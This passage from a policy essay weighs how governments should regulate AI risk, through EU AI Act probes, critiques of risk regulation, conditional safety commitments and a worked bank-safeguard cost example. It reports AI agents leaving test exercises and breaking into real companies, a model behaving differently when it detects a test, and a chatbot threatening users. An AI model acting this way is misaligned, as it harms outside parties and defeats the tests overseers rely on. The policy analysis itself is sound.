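The break-ins may become the first major test of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. The office had reportedly asked how the companies test and contain their models. On December 4, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) carried a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report that both companies could expect formal investigations. Two days later the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open the investigations as early as December, and the fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

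Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which may cover at least some of the exercises, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world, and the Commission can answer that the models were in fact attacking real companies. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale.

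If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to consider both the damage and whether the companies should have foreseen that a model might leave its exercise, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks in advance. That risk was hypothetical before 2026, but now that it has happened several times, a developer would find it very hard to call the next case unforeseeable.

### What the word "risk" leaves out

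Kaminski's more basic objection to such laws is that legislators who treat the harms of AI as risks seldom consider whether anyone should use the technology at all. Calling something a risk, rather than a danger to be avoided, implies that people will accept it for the sake of some benefit. Legislators therefore tend to assume that the technology will be used and look for ways to fix it.

One of her examples is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. Each patient it passed over had suffered a specific harm. Yet the researchers who discovered the problem did not call for an end to the algorithm, only for changes that would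 make it less biased. (In this case they may have been right, since a corrected version could direct care to the people who need it most.)

Kaminski's second concern is that risk regulation works best when officials can measure the harm. They can count crashes and wrong doses, but not injuries to dignity or autonomy. People also disagree about what fairness means, so a developer who tests a system for fairness has to choose a definition first, which is a political choice even if it may look technical. Similarly, when regulators dealt with cancer-causing chemicals in food, they converted the results of animal studies to people using a factor of 100, which looked scientific but which they had chosen largely by intuition.

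The third concern is redress. Risk regulation deals with whole populations, so a modest benefit to many people can obscure a severe harm to a few. It also usually pays nothing to the people it fails to protect. In the pharmacy example, a rule could have required the chain to test its assistant before launch, but it would not have compensated the two customers who ended up in hospital. Likewise, California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from a developer but gives injured people no claim of their own. Kaminski adds that lawsuits alert regulators to new kinds of harm, and without lawsuits the rules may stop improving.

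Kaminski, who has herself argued for risk regulation, also gives strong reasons for it. A person harmed by an AI system may be unable to find out how it reached its decision or to prove which company was at fault. Expert witnesses are expensive. If a million people each lose a few dollars, hardly any will sue. Courts usually act only after the damage is done, whereas a regulator can require a safer design before anyone is hurt.

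Budish would keep the idea of risk but rely less on numbers and let the people affected take part in deciding which risks matter. This would help with harms to dignity or fairness, but it would not compensate anyone and would make decisions harder to predict.

Lawsuits do not reliably remedy the harms that Kaminski thinks regulators overlook, because courts also prefer harms they can see and measure. In the *TransUnion* case, the Supreme Court found that 6,332 people with false and insulting labels in their files had no concrete injury. Kaminski's argument therefore supports having both regulation and individual claims better than it supports replacing one with the other.

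The EU has moved some way in that direction since Kaminski wrote about the draft AI Act. The final version lets people complain to the authorities and, for many high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Neither right includes compensation. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, will let people claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI system for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, if the system goes on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software will have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

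## Which conception should guide decisions about AI

A law can base duties on past harm, scenarios and forecasts, but officials still have to choose between them when they conflict. Suppose an agency is considering a safeguard for the AI systems that banks use to move money. The safeguard would cost $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, and would prevent a failure costing the banks and their customers $10 billion. No such failure has happened. Someone has written a scenario of how one could, and nobody has found a step in it that wouldn't work. Forecasters put the chance of the failure in the next ten years at between 0.1% and 2%.

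The safeguard is worth its $50 million cost if the probability is above 0.5%, since 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. The forecasts fall on both sides of 0.5%. People who accept all these facts can still give the agency different advice, because they disagree about which kind of evidence should count most.

### Respond to observed harm first

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026) argues that governments should beware of regulating for speculative harms and prepare to react quickly to evidence of real ones. The writer, a chartered engineer who works on complex software, fears that uncertainty will be used to justify restrictions, which will then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Early rules may also shape a technology in ways that are harder to undo than the rules themselves, and they may protect established companies from new competitors.

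The essay proposes an observatory with enough technical staff to see how people are using AI. It would collect reports of incidents and near misses and pass its findings to authorities that could quickly change a system or restrict its use. On this view, the agency should watch the banks closely but not yet require the safeguard.

However, watching for the failure itself would teach the agency almost nothing unless a failure happened, which would cost $10 billion. The banks have a 98% chance of getting through ten years without a failure if the risk over that period is 2%, and a 99.9% chance if it is 0.1%. If the agency began by thinking these two risk figures equally likely, ten years without a failure would lower the probability it gives the 2% figure only from 50% to 49.5%.

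As prof serious points out, evidence from tests and near misses should allow the authorities to act before people suffer harm. This is sensible, but it gives up observed harm as the standard. Deciding which tests to run requires a scenario, and giving the observatory access to the banks' data probably requires a law passed before any harm has been observed. The remaining disagreement is about how good a scenario has to be. The essay accepts precautions against failures that have a "credible technical basis", which is close to the EU court's distinction in the antibiotics case between supported risks and conjecture.

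In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) ranks risks more strictly. Level 1 contains "observable" risks, namely job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Level 2 contains "speculative" risks, such as a superintelligent AI with harmful goals. El Louadi wants governments to focus on level 1. He argues that attention to level 2 wastes money, helps dominant companies escape regulation and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

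The ranking is less empirical than it looks, because its main figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. It also goes out of date. El Louadi found no observed case of misaligned superintelligence, and there still isn't one. But within a year, Anthropic had blamed real break-ins on its models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Those models were not superintelligent, but the break-ins were evidence about part of a scenario he had treated as purely speculative.

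### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

El Louadi's complaint is a common one. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, observed that the British government had centred its global AI summit on safety rather than on privacy, work or human rights. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) quotes a related warning from Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that debates about new AI laws should not distract from the laws that already apply.

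Thierer (2012) made the same argument about the internet in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, writing that panics about technology often divert attention from "actual, far more serious risks". His examples of exaggerated threats included some to online privacy, but El Louadi counts surveillance among the real dangers. People who agree that panics distract from real risks may therefore disagree about which fears are exaggerated.

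The complaint also depends on a chain of causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, those who make the complaint would still have to show that hype makes people neglect present harms.

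Part of the complaint can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and the UK according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

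This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry, so that a new fear must displace an old one. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed people after showing them some headlines. They did not test whether talk of catastrophe changes how legislators and funders divide their time and money, which are scarce in a way that worry isn't. A legislative committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on hiring software, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that remain open.

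Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle for attention and funding between AI ethics, which has long studied injustice and other tangible harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. They had an AI model classify about 3,500 papers from the two fields. According to its classifications, 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 papers were written to discredit it. So the two fields mostly ignore each other, but someone would have to trace the grants to find out whether one takes money from the other.

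Talk of extinction also may not capture much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction mobilise the public less than warnings of concrete harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Legislators may respond differently.

### Act before there is proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reject the demand for observed harm because they think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements, and may neglect the subtler bias that remains after developers train a model not to make them.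 A good record can also precede a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, nine safe flights in a row would still happen 91% of the time.

Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of some people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such requests to delay regulation, and some recent objections to AI laws sound so similar that Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which quotation comes from which debate. This uncomfortable resemblance doesn't show that the objections to AI laws are wrong. When the tobacco quotation appeared in 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

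Their main proposal is more modest than this argument might suggest. It calls for process regulation, which governs how developers work on AI, rather than substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban but is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce information. They list 15 process goals, which include registering the most capable models, getting outsiders to assess risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they found nine of the 15 fully in place in the EU and one in the United States, though California has since adopted several.

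Companies have good reason not to write dangers down unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone win a lawsuit against the company.

But documents won't stop an irreversible harm, such as the spread of an engineered virus. To prevent one, a government may have to impose restrictions before it has proof, and those restrictions can be mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

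A defender of precaution can reply that governments could repeal mistaken encryption rules, which would limit the money and freedom lost, but could not reverse a pandemic. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when a harm is irreversible. It is less decisive when the restriction would also be hard to undo, as prof serious fears it may be with a young technology.

The banks' $10 billion loss would be serious, but a rich country could recover from it, so irreversibility adds little to the case for the safeguard. A strict believer in precaution would still require the safeguard now, because it costs only 0.5% of the loss. Casper and colleagues' argument instead supports first making the banks document and test their systems.

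### Act on expected value

Someone who maximises expected value needs a single probability, and here the decision depends on how they average the forecasts. At the arithmetic mean of the lowest and highest forecasts, 1.05%, the safeguard is well worth its cost, but at their geometric mean, 0.45%, it is slightly too expensive.

| Probability of failure | Expected loss | Expected loss minus cost of safeguard |
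|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest forecast) | $10 million | −$40 million |
| 0.45% (geometric mean) | $45 million | −$5 million |
| 1.05% (arithmetic mean) | $105 million | $55 million |
| 2% (highest forecast) | $200 million | $150 million |

Even so, there is a good argument for calculating. If the agency rejects the safeguard because of its cost, it is acting as if the probability were below 0.5%, so it can't avoid making a judgment about the probability. It only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below 0.5%. If the safeguard cost $5 million instead of $50 million, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, below every forecast, and the forecasters' disagreement would no longer affect the decision.

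The method works much less well for human extinction. A 1% chance of an event that would kill eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance means 800,000. If the loss also includes everyone who might have lived later, it has no obvious limit, so almost any probability above zero seems to justify any precaution, and the forecast hardly affects the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

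One reply is that the agency should multiply the loss by the amount a measure would reduce the probability, rather than by the whole probability. This stops the argument from justifying every measure, since a halt to AI development that some countries ignored might reduce the risk very little, or even increase it. But nobody can check the size of that reduction either. Officials may also interpret the same probability very differently. While at the Federal Trade Commission, Khan called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

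### Choose policies that help whichever forecast is right

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to look for policies that don't depend on the forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, with people still in control. To deal with catastrophic risks, they mainly recommend resilience, which they define in the later essay as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm".

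Kapoor and Narayanan take computer security as their model. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report bugs, tested programs automatically and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

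By contrast, a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They therefore expect such a policy to need ever stricter controls and to leave society badly prepared if the barrier fails.

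*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One reader asked whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This is a serious objection, because a policy can pass one test and fail the other. Screening orders for biological material probably passes both, but better software repairs would do much less against an AI system that had escaped human control. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, which has the same title as the essay, one of the essay's four groups of policies assumes that AI will remain under human control, so that group does depend on a forecast.

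There may also be less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that people are already adopting AI quickly, and cites a coding tool said to have a million daily users. The law professor Paul Ohm reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work favourably for Jotwell, but thinks they rely too heavily on resilience and should pay more attention to how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful.

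Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but schools, hospitals and taxpayers would then have to pay for protection against misuse of those companies' products. They also concede that the US government is not good at coordinating the many organisations that would have to take part.

Some measures still appeal to people with very different forecasts. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) finds that the two rival schools largely agree on near-term policy priorities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist and Khan) also supports some preparation despite substantial uncertainty about how much AI will speed up its own development.

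For the banks, this approach means looking for a safeguard that is useful even if the $10 billion failure never happens. Suppose the same $50 million could buy better backup systems that would prevent both the failure and $40 million of ordinary breakdowns. The backups would break even at the lowest forecast and save money at every higher one, so the agency could stop arguing about the probability.

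### Produce the missing evidence

Sometimes no such policy exists, and the government again has to choose between acting too early and acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an evidence dilemma. The previous edition warned that if AI's abilities advanced suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage and recommends policies that would produce better evidence.

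Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models. He and other critics had objected that the bill dealt with risks nobody had observed. In addition to observed harm, Bommasani and colleagues would use evidence from historical comparisons, models, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a system fail. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The comparison overstates how reliable predictions about AI are, because no tested theory like nuclear physics supports them.

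Their historical cases are more useful. Tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products did harm and misrepresented it to the public. In such cases, a government can get better evidence by making companies share what they know. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies publish more about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that the state collect reports of harm after a model's release. They also advise legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

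A government can also use research as an excuse for never deciding. Casper and colleagues raised this worry about an earlier article by Bommasani and others, which set four milestones for AI policy, including a list of risks and a list of possible policies. They thought the milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. The California report is much more specific, and many of its recommendations match Casper and colleagues' process rules. But it deliberately takes no position on particular laws, so it doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a restriction.

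### Decide in advance what finding would be enough

A company or government can close that gap with a conditional commitment, which is a promise to introduce a particular safeguard if a test gives a particular result. Bommasani and colleagues report that many AI companies have published safety frameworks of this kind.

Anthropic's framework in early 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need these safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google also uses an earlier warning level, which its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. This meant that a version released within months might be able to cut the cost of major cyberattacks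 by a factor of ten or more.

Such a commitment uses all three conceptions of risk. A hypothetical risk, in this case the story of a novice who builds a weapon, shows which ability to test for. The test result is the basis for a prediction about how dangerous the model will be in use. Records of real harm can later show whether the threshold was too high. A conditional commitment also lets people who disagree about the forecast agree on a rule. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away will expect the promise to require very little for now, while someone who thinks it will arrive next year will expect the safeguard then too.

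How well the promise works depends on its trigger. People can disagree about what counts as "significantly" helping a novice, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in use. Companies usually write their own commitments and can change them. The trigger may also come too late if it applies only when a company releases a model. Anthropic's models, for example, entered other organisations' systems during tests that ran without the safeguards used in its released products.

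A legislature could fix some of these problems by writing the trigger into law and having outsiders run the test. It could also require the safeguard whenever the result is unclear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Companies would then have a reason to produce good evidence, because a poor test would no longer save them money.

### When more evidence is worth its cost

The agency in the bank example could set a trigger too. Suppose the forecasters disagree mainly about whether a faulty AI system could get huge false payments past the banks' other checks. Those who say 2% believe it could, and those who say 0.1% believe it couldn't. A test of this would show which forecast to use.

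If the agency thinks the two forecasts equally likely to be right, it should require the safeguard even without a test. The expected benefit, after subtracting the cost, is

(0.5 × $150 million) − (0.5 × $40 million) = $55 million

With a perfect and immediate test, the agency would require the safeguard only if the higher forecast was right, and would save the $40 million otherwise:

(0.5 × $150 million) + (0.5 × $0) = $75 million

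The test is therefore worth up to $20 million. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, it is worth $10.5 million, and at 80% it is worth only $1 million. At 75% it is worth nothing, because the agency would do better to require the safeguard even after a reassuring result. Ten more years of clean records would be worthless for the same reason, since they would lower the agency's confidence in the higher forecast only from 50% to 49.5%.

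Delay also reduces the value of a test. Suppose a perfect test takes a year. If the agency waits for the result before requiring the safeguard, the banks spend that year unprotected, and the test is worth $12.5 million. If the agency requires the safeguard at once and drops it after a reassuring result, the test is worth $18 million. Acting first is better because the banks pay $5 million a year and can stop paying. If they had to spend the whole $50 million at the start, they could not recover the money after a reassuring result, and the agency would do better to wait.

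If the agency instead found the lower forecast more convincing, and gave the 2% forecast only a 10% chance of being right, it should not require the safeguard on the present evidence. A perfect and immediate test would still be worth $15 million, because it might show that the safeguard was needed. Without a test, the agency should require the safeguard only if its confidence in the 2% forecast rises above about 21%.
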